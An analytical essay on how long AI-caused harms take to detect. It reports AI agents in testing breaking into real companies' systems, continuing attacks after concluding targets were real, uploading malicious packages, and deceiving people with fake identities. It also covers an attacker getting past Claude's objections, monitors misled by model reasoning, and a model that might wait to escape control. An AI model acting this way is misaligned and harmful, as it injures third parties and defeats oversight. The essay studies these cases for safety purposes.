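OpenAI also checked whether the safeguards on its public products would have caught the agents. Its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer that examines an agent's riskier actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software of its public coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold.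 OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than the original problem. OpenAI was checking records it already knew contained an attack, and it does not give a false alarm rate. A classifier that flags dangerous output during a hacking test will also flag agents that are following the test's instructions, so it would not necessarily have helped identify the ones that had escaped. The hundredfold reduction is also a best case. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and one capable agent may be enough. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how one agent found a way to extract files and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

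The more fundamental problem on 27 June was that nobody decided to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders have 30 minutes after receiving a severe alert to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A rule like that would have made pausing the default in June, when responders apparently needed a good reason to stop the run.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

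OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

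Almost all of the delay here was time to alert. Nobody was looking for a problem in April, so nobody received an alarm. Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

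The evidence was in the logs in plain English. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, then continued the attack. An internal research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the record.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The removal came long before Anthropic knew there was anything to investigate. Removing the package didn't require knowing where it came from, but only Anthropic could fix the test that had produced it.

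A search of old logs can miss incidents too. In Anthropic's first scan, the AI agent used to find the relevant records overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed this in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further case as serious as the first four.

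Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because Claude had repeatedly written that it thought the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still went ahead unless the evidence was unmistakable. A developer that stopped at the first explanation might have fixed the network connection without addressing the model's behaviour.

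Like OpenAI, Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on the old records. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning stated firmly that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor too. This is a serious weakness in a method that developers increasingly depend on, and a test that reported only an average catch rate could easily hide it.

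### A false tip, and other cases

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the tip. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

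The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But filling in a form on a public website looks nothing like an attack, so a monitor built to detect hacking would be unlikely to flag it. To recognise the problem, someone had to notice that the website was real, that the information was invented and that the police might act on it.

Another case became known because the testers were outside the company. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's trials. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model's internet access was intentional this time. Liu and Gold report for CNN that the model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

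Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins during testing. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had entered three companies' systems. Four developers were affected within a few months, so one careless team cannot explain all the incidents.

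These cases are a selection of known incidents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The selection also excludes incidents that nobody has noticed yet, whose detection delays are still growing.

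In the table below, the delay ends when the company running the model recognised what had happened or, for the false tip, when Anthropic informed the police.

| Incident | First act | End of delay | Length | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents evading their restrictions | 8 May | 20 July | 73 days | An OpenAI team, about 26 May |
| OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face, by 13 July |
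| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About three months | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About seven months | Anthropic, after gathering records for METR |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days | Anthropic |

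## Who can notice harm that the developer cannot see?

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct those incidents because they had run the agents and kept the records. A developer has no such records when someone runs its model elsewhere, and only some of them when someone splits a project among several companies' models. The harm may then go unnoticed unless an outsider, such as a security firm, a DNA synthesis company or a reporter, spots it.

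### Where the developer has no records

Developers are least able to see harm from open-weight models. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's files permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, although they may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

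A hosting company may be able to notice harm that the developer cannot see. The strongest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many people rent access from a hosting company, which can check the traffic if it chooses to. People who want to avoid this can run a model on their own machines, and Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) shows users of criminal forums recommending that. They would not need expensive servers to run a capable model, because according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI within a year or less.

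Most reasons for running a model privately are legitimate. A hospital, for example, may do it to keep patient data on site. The developer then depends on the hospital to notice if an employee misuses the model. If the customer is the attacker, nobody is watching for misuse.

Theft would be worse in one respect, because a thief could get a company's newest model long before any open-weight model matched it. The company might detect the theft, for instance from an unusually large transfer out of its network, but it would not see what the thief did with the model.

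When criminals use several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a fraud service that reads stolen email accounts and drafts messages to trick a victim's colleagues into sending money. It runs the incriminating steps on two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, hosted by the company Groq, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only to translate stolen emails for criminals who don't read English. OpenAI would have had little reason to investigate a translation. Groq could have seen much more. Meta probably saw nothing, even though the service relied mostly on its models.

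### How long monitoring covers a capability

A developer's monitoring covers a dangerous capability only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it too. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. AISI gave 70 short hacking tasks to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found that it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

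| Tester | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable current estimate. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The true gap could be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. It could also be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public questions.

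An average lag also gives little indication of when open-weight models will match a particular jump in ability. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. If criminals start using the closed model in February and its developer recognises this in May, the developer has about two months to study the misuse and warn potential victims before others can do the same thing with a model it can't monitor. Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident it overlooked in its first search. With a similar delay, the developer in this example would recognise the misuse around September,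 after the open-weight model was already available.

A developer can lengthen this period by offering a model through its own service before publishing the files. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's files to finish safety work. By October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Epoch AI also found that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

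### The breach of Mexican government systems

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science reports that the stolen data included tax records on 195 million people. Check Point Research attributes the operation to one person, while Live Science attributes it to a small group. Over 34 sessions, Claude carried out 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts, or about five per prompt.

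Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, brought the campaign to light, rather than either AI company. It was testing new ways to observe hackers online when it found attackers' records that anyone could open, including long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic then investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial systems, says that Gambit recovered the material in late February. That was about two months after the attacks began and probably after they had ended.

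Anthropic's own records had contained warnings. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding security flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, writing, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." The attacker stopped arguing, gave Claude detailed standing instructions, and carried on. Claude's hacking ability was already well known, so this was a failure of a safeguard rather than a capability that tests had missed.

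Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make them sound dramatic. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, while Gambit and Dragos describe OpenAI's models analysing stolen data. These last two accounts could both be true, since a model can refuse to attack a network and still summarise a file.

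Dragos did its own analysis of more than 350 of the attacker's files, mostly scripts that Claude had written, and its findings support the main story. The analysis focused on one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but Claude on its own identified one server as a link to the utility's control systems and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

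That failed attempt is a precursor to an attack on a city's water supply, and the public knows about it because the attacker was careless. The bans may not have ended the operation. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, discusses the breach alongside June 2026 activity that also involved several AI models, and appears to consider the two connected.

### What a victim can tell about the attacker's tools

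If one of the Mexican agencies had caught the intruder, its logs would have recorded the commands but not who or what had written them. Check Point Research argues that an AI's commands resemble a skilled person's closely enough to escape current defences. Each operation in its digest came to light through the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, not through a victim's security system. One operation used a tool called Bissa Scanner, which had been running since September 2025 and had broken into more than 900 systems by the time researchers described it in April 2026. They found it because its operator had left a server exposed.

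Hugging Face did better and recognised within days that its intruders were AI agents. But it is an AI company with capable security staff, so its success is weak evidence that a water utility would do as well.

An attack's speed can suggest that AI was involved. Dragos found that most of the methods used in Monterrey were already public, but that the attacker built and revised tools unusually quickly. However, conventional attack software is also fast, and a patient attacker can slow an AI down. A victim who correctly suspects AI still has to identify the model, and the attacker may have used several. Bissa Scanner's operator also collected other people's keys to AI services. An attacker who uses such keys can mislead even the AI developer about who is responsible.

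The most informative evidence is therefore the conversation between attacker and model. The developer has it if the model runs on the developer's own service. Otherwise an investigator has to get it from the attacker's machines, as Gambit did. Once police have identified a suspect, they can sometimes get it by seizing the suspect's phone.

Outside evidence also lets others check the developer's claims. Check Point Research says that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account of the Chinese espionage campaign because Anthropic had published none of the technical traces they needed to look for the attack themselves. In the Mexican case, by contrast, a second firm could examine the files.

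### DNA companies and hospitals

For biological weapons, the most useful outside observers may be companies outside the AI industry that make DNA to order. People who want to build a virus from its genome usually have to buy DNA from one of them. Many of these companies compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A suspicious order can reveal an attempt before anyone has built the virus. However, screening helps only at the companies that do it, and it works best for known threats. An AI-designed protein might be dangerous without closely resembling any of them.

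AI developers and DNA suppliers normally don't have each other's records, so each sees only part of a project, and that part might look innocent alone. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic could read a grant application but could not see what the laboratory bought, while a DNA supplier would see the purchases but not the plans.

If someone uses a model to help cause an outbreak, hospital doctors may notice several patients with the same rare illness, and public health laboratories can identify the pathogen and look for it in sewage. By then people are already infected, and the disease may have spread for days before any of them felt ill. The pathogen's genome may contain signs of engineering, but it cannot show whether a model helped. Disease surveillance is essential for limiting an outbreak, but it would give an AI developer little to act on unless investigators also found the people responsible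 and their computers.

### Journalists and incident collections

Most public knowledge of AI harm comes through the press. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports and combines reports about the same event into one entry. Its editor Daniel Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of the incidents they cover reach the database.

Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Of these, 27 involved scams and impersonation and 25 involved political influence. Only 11 were filed under AI agents and cybersecurity, and no heading covered biological or chemical weapons. Atherton warns against using these counts to measure how often harm occurs. For example, the batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because reports about an election there led Atherton to search earlier local news for incidents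 that the international press had ignored.

The entries can also arrive very late. One of the new entries concerns an arrest in Maryland in June 2021, allegedly based on a mistaken facial recognition match. Another concerns a stabbing at a Finnish school in May 2025, which the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT's help. Nobody could use a record with such delays to raise an alarm, though the delays matter little to a historian.

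The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor than the AI Incident Database, and it also draws on news articles. It lists about 18,000 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many as the database had recorded by the end of July. The totals differ because the two use different methods and different criteria for what counts.

The OECD recorded the Mexican campaign as two separate entries. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) is dated 25 February, when the press reported the breach, although the attacks had begun two months earlier. *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), dated May, covers the attack in Monterrey. Anyone counting entries would count the campaign twice, and using the entry dates to study trends would place its two parts more than two months apart.

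These collections still help researchers see which kinds of harm recur, and they preserve cases that would otherwise be lost in local newspapers. But they include only harms that somebody else has already noticed and connected with AI.

### What AI companies tell one another

AI companies could fill in some of each other's blind spots by comparing what they see. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do so. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

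- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks that work
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum argues that a narrow agreement gets relevant facts to the people who can act on them, and that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or helping a competitor. It also considers voluntary sharing better than formal reporting for near misses and other early warnings. This is sensible, because a company may not know for some time whether a strange event was important.

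The public has little evidence of how well this works. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. It omits how many warnings they exchanged, how quickly they did so, and whether one company's warning ever helped another find an attacker. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, had called the details of the agreement's use "unclear". Some secrecy is justified because a published list of working jailbreaks would help criminals, but publishing the number of warnings and the typical time to pass one on would not carry that risk.

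Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that copy their models by collecting the models' answers. This is one known use of the channel, and it serves the companies' commercial interests as well as safety.

In the Mexican case, OpenAI credited Gambit with contacting it, although Anthropic may also have told OpenAI. The case would have been a good test of the agreement, because two members each held part of the evidence. An attack that also used an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Z.ai would be harder to piece together, since neither company belongs to the Forum. The Future of Life Institute found no public sign that xAI, which makes the Grok models, systematically shared such information with others in the industry.

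### How drug safety compares

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted harm goes unnoticed, but researchers have measured the equivalent for drugs. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed, for a median of 11.7 years, 222 drugs that the US regulator approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems came to light after approval for 71 of them (32%). The regulator responded 123 times, with safety notices, prominent "boxed" warnings and three withdrawals. For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first response was 4.2 years.

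Drug trials miss these problems for some of the same reasons that AI evaluations do. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If nobody in a trial of 1,000 patients suffers a particular reaction, its rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, by the same rule that applied to 10,000 clean requests. Haste may also contribute, since medicines that the regulator approved close to its deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety events, though this does not prove that the deadline caused them.

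Problems appeared sooner for cancer drugs approved through a fast-track process. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 drugs (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. Its definition of a safety action included more routine warnings, so the 69% is not directly comparable with the 32%.

Doctors also fail to report most drug side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. For serious reactions in hospitals, the median was 95%. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still describes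 under-reporting as a major limitation. AI incident reporting is newer and has fewer trained reporters, so it is probably no more complete.

Drug monitoring works despite this because the same harm happens to many patients. Suppose a drug damages the liver of 100 people and doctors have a 6% chance of reporting each case. The regulator can expect about six reports, and the chance that it receives at least one is 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 99.8%. If a model helps with a single attack and the chance that anyone reports its role is also 6%, there is a 94% chance that nobody will report it. People would notice a catastrophic attack, but they might not find out that a model had helped.

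Attackers also change their methods or move to another model when a developer bans them, whereas a drug's side effects don't change once doctors begin looking for them. A doctor who suspects a side effect can usually look up what the patient took, but Gambit had to identify the models used in Mexico from conversations the attacker had left where anyone could read them.

Drug regulators also have much more time. A medicine can stay in use for decades, so a warning after 4.2 years still protects future patients. If open-weight models kept trailing closed models by the current lag, they would by then have had a closed model's dangerous capability for more than three years.

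## Which kinds of harm give a warning before a catastrophe?

Some harms that people might cause with AI would start small and recur, as drug side effects do, but others could be catastrophic the first time an attempt succeeds.

### From fraud to engineered epidemics

Fraud usually gives plenty of warning. If a model became very good at it, Karnofsky thinks early thefts might push banks to spend more on fraud detection, perhaps using the same AI, before losses grew very large. He worries more about harms that could cost tens of billions of dollars even after people had seen the danger and responded.

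His argument assumes that victims notice the harm. Someone whose savings disappear will usually call the bank, but many of the 25,000 people who chatted with invented characters on the dating apps may never have realised they were talking to a machine.

Most cybercrime also happens repeatedly, and thieves who break into one company often leave evidence that helps others protect themselves. The damage has so far been limited. Karnofsky puts the cost of major cyberattacks at tens of billions of dollars in some years, but many years had no such attacks. The worst recent case he mentions is NotPetya, malicious software that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017.

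An engineered epidemic is at the other extreme, because a virus keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Karnofsky compares the possible cost with that of COVID-19, which ran to trillions of dollars. But a failed attempt may hurt nobody and have no noticeable effect except a bad smell.

Attacks on infrastructure fall between fraud and epidemics in how much warning they give. Criminals who target a single utility, as in Monterrey, give other utilities a warning. Karnofsky is more concerned that AI could help a state of moderate means disable power and water plants on a large scale, something the United States reportedly planned for at least once. A state that had quietly gained access to dozens of plants would have good reason to wait until a war began and then shut them all down at once. The only warning would be the intrusions themselves, which defenders would have to find while the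 plants were still working. Karnofsky thinks the case for extremely high damage is weaker for these attacks than for biological weapons.

It is also unclear whether loss of control over AI agents would give a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines it as models exceeding their authorised limits until a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. The institute expects this to happen gradually at first and then suddenly. The gradual phase should produce many warnings, and the break-ins of 2026 may be some of them, but people could still switch off the agents involved. A more capable model might understand that a failed attempt would lead its developer to restrict it, and so wait until it expected to succeed.

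### A simple model of warning

The simple model below uses invented figures to illustrate why the number of small early events is so important.

Suppose that precursors occur at a rate of a per year and catastrophes at a rate of c per year. Someone recognises each precursor for what it is with probability d, so recognised precursors arrive at a rate of ad. If all these events are independent, the chance that a recognised precursor arrives before the first catastrophe is ad/(ad + c). Defenders then need a time t to respond, and the chance that no catastrophe strikes while they do so is e^(−ct). If the response always works, the chance that they get a warning and act on it in time is:

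[ad/(ad + c)] × e^(−ct)

In every row of the table, c is 0.1, which means one catastrophe per decade on average.

| Kind of harm | Precursors per year (a) | Chance of recognising each one (d) | Response time in years (t) | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent precursors | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 98% |
| The same, with poor recognition | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94% |
| The same, with a slow response | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 90% |
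| Rare precursors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17% |
| The same, with an instant response | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 17% |
| The same, with better recognition | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| The same, with perfect recognition | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 66% |

When precursors are rare, responding faster barely helps, because the catastrophe usually comes before anyone has recognised a warning. The outcome depends mainly on ad/c, the number of recognised precursors per catastrophe, which is 100 in the first row and 0.2 in the fourth. Defenders don't want more attempted attacks, so they can improve this ratio only by recognising more of the attempts or making catastrophes less likely. Even if they recognised every attempt in the fourth row, they would still fail about a third of the time.

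When precursors are common, response time matters more than the share of precursors detected. Taking a year to respond instead of five weeks does more harm than missing nine out of ten precursors.

Nobody knows the real values of a and d, because observers can count only the precursors that somebody recognised. That count gives the product a × d, but not a or d separately. Two known attempts in a decade could mean that there were only two, or that there were 20 and people missed 18.

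Few biological attacks have been recorded. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) cites an estimate that bioterrorism makes up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. The review *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* identifies only two perpetrators who attacked people with highly dangerous pathogens or toxins in those 42 years. They were the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and a US bioweapons researcher who posted anthrax spores to politicians in 2001.

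The catastrophe rate is even harder to estimate, because terrorists have never caused an engineered epidemic. By the same rule that applied to clean test results, 42 years without one are compatible with a rate of up to 3/42, or about 0.07 a year. The true rate in that period was probably far lower, but those years provide little evidence about the rate when anyone can consult an AI model about virology.

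### What happened in Oregon and Japan

Three attacks from before the AI era show how people treat a precursor when they meet one.

| Attack | First signs | When authorities understood it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in Oregon, 1984 | Illness within days | About a year later | Officials closed salad bars but blamed poor food handling |
| Anthrax in Tokyo, 1993 | Complaints about a smell, on the same day | After March 1995 | The cult left the building and carried on elsewhere |
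| Sarin in Matsumoto, 1994 | Deaths the same night | Within about five months | Police planned raids, but the cult attacked Tokyo first |

The Oregon attackers belonged to a commune led by the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh. They wanted to win a county election, but other residents greatly outnumbered them, so they decided to make those residents too ill to vote. Turner and colleagues describe a trial on 29 August 1984, when members gave visiting officials water containing salmonella. One official, a county judge, spent four days in hospital. In September, teams from the commune contaminated food at ten restaurants in the town of The Dalles, and 751 people fell ill, all of whom survived.

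Doctors identified the bacterium within four days of the first cases, but investigators struggled to work out how it had reached the food. In November they concluded that restaurant staff had handled food improperly. This did not explain well why the same unusual strain had turned up in different dishes at different restaurants, or why takeaway customers and guests at private banquets had not fallen ill. In February 1985 the congressman James Weaver told the House of Representatives that the cause was sabotage, and pointed to the officials who had fallen ill in August. His critics called him paranoid. Proof came only after the commune collapsed, when members confessed and investigators found a vial of the same strain in its laboratory. A medical journal published a detailed study, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), 13 years after the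 attack.

The response still did some good. Turner and colleagues list closer attention from health officials as one reason the group gave up large-scale poisoning. Closing a salad bar removes contaminated food whether a careless cook or a cult member contaminated it. But closing salad bars would not have helped against a group that changed its method, as Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly did.

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world would soon end and eventually decided to hasten its end. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult drove trucks around the Tokyo area in 1990 and sprayed what it believed to be botulinum toxin near the parliament, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

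The next attempt drew 118 complaints from residents in a single day. On 1 July 1993, a device on the roof of Aum's building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, sprayed a foul-smelling mist. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004), officials had already asked to inspect the building, but the cult had refused. Officials now collected some of the dark, jelly-like fluid running down the walls and refrigerated it. The cult agreed to leave, and officials inspected the empty building two weeks later.

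Nobody tested the fluid for bacteria in 1993. The public learned in May 1996, nearly three years after the release, that Aum had been trying to start an anthrax epidemic. When a laboratory received the one remaining sample in November 1999, about half a teaspoon was left. It contained a harmless anthrax strain used in animal vaccines, at a tiny fraction of the concentration a weapon would need. A survey of local doctors found no cases of anthrax. Still, a laboratory that found the bacteria in 1993 might have exposed the cult some 20 months before it attacked the Tokyo subway.

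Aum turned to sarin, a nerve gas. Japan's Ministry of Justice records that in May 1994 followers put sarin on the car of a lawyer who represented the cult's victims, and he was poisoned when he drove the car. Seven weeks later, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, beside a dormitory where three judges hearing a case against Aum were living. The gas killed eight people.

The police first suspected a victim, Yoshiyuki Kono, a machinery salesman who lived next to the site and had called for help when his wife lost consciousness (The Japan Times, 2014). But Schreiber (2026), a journalist who was following Aum at the time, writes that within a month police had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to a company controlled by the cult. In October a detective dressed as a hiker collected soil near one of its plants, and by mid-November government chemists had found traces of sarin in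 it. A national newspaper reported the discovery on its front page on New Year's Day.

The police therefore had strong evidence four months before the attack on Tokyo, and spent those months preparing to search the cult's buildings. Aum learned of the plan, and on 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on five subway trains heading for the district that houses the national police headquarters. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, counted 12 dead and nearly 3,800 injured, and says the cult was trying to kill as many police officers as possible before the raids began. Schreiber now puts the death toll at 14. The police raided the cult within 48 hours of the attack.

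People saw the warning at Matsumoto and largely understood it, but did not act on it in time. The case also breaks the model's assumption that the catastrophe is independent of the response, because the planned response set the date of the attack. A slow response is therefore riskier than the model implies if the attackers can see it coming.

The precursors were also not independent, because one group, Aum, made all the attempts. A single early arrest might have prevented everything that followed. But Bleek points out that the cult was emboldened when its earlier crimes had no consequences, and he argues that failed attacks may signal more successful ones to come.

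Aum failed so often because it made many mistakes. It probably never had a dangerous strain of anthrax or a strain that produced botulinum toxin, it did not purify what it grew, and its sprayer leaked. An AI model that corrected some of these mistakes would make such a group more dangerous and prevent some of the harmless failures that might reveal it. But a group that asks a model why its experiment failed leaves a record on somebody's server. Like the evidence Aum left in a refrigerator, that record is useful only if someone examines it.

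### How many people catch a virus before anyone finds it in sewage?

If nobody recognises the preparations for a biological attack, the next chance to detect it comes once people are infected. Laboratories can look for the virus by sequencing the genetic material in sewage. Unlike ordinary tests, which look for particular viruses, untargeted sequencing can in principle reveal any virus, including one nobody has seen before.

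The sensitivity of wastewater sequencing varies widely. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how much of the genetic material in sewage would come from the COVID-19 virus if 1% of local people caught it in a week. Their estimates ranged from about 0.4 fragments per billion in the least sensitive of the US studies they analysed to about 240 in the most sensitive.

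Suppose a laboratory sequences a billion fragments a week from one city's sewage and raises the alarm when it has found ten from a new virus, the lowest threshold that Grimm and colleagues consider. The number of viral fragments is roughly proportional to the number of infections, so their estimates can be used to calculate the size of the outbreak at that point. At the higher sensitivity, the laboratory would find its ten fragments once about 0.04% of the population had caught the virus, or about 400 people in a city of a million. At the lower sensitivity, about 26% would have caught it, or 260,000 people. If the laboratory waited for 100 fragments to be confident, it would need about 4,000 infections even at the higher sensitivity.

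Adding probes that pick out known respiratory viruses can cut the cost of detection more than twentyfold. But the probes work only for viruses chosen in advance, and Grimm and colleagues warn that the probes may make the method less sensitive to unexpected viruses.

Some recent results in early pathogen detection are encouraging. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit in this field, reports that a network it belongs to found measles in sewage from more than a million people when only one of them had the disease. SecureBio adds that it can't judge the method's sensitivity without knowing how many cases the network missed. SecureBio's fastest result so far took seven days from collecting a sample to notifying a local health partner. If infections doubled every three days, 400 cases would become about 2,000 in that time. SecureBio sees a way to reduce the delay to five days, and eventually to three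 if it can raise enough money.

The network's other limit is coverage. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes the network's first two years, when it sampled 27 sites serving 13 million people, or about 4% of the US population. The network could detect an outbreak that began elsewhere only after it reached one of those sites.

Finding an epidemic at 400 cases instead of 260,000 could save many lives, but the attack would already have harmed those 400 people.

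### The debate over warning shots

People who worry about AI causing human extinction have long debated whether smaller disasters will come first. *What is a "warning shot"?* defines a warning shot as an event caused by AI that greatly increases concern about this risk, and traces the term to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Its example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre but fails before doing much harm.

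People who expect warning shots usually reason that weaker systems will attempt dangerous things before stronger ones can succeed at them, and that governments often regulate an industry after people have died. In the model's terms, they believe that a is high and that d will be high enough.

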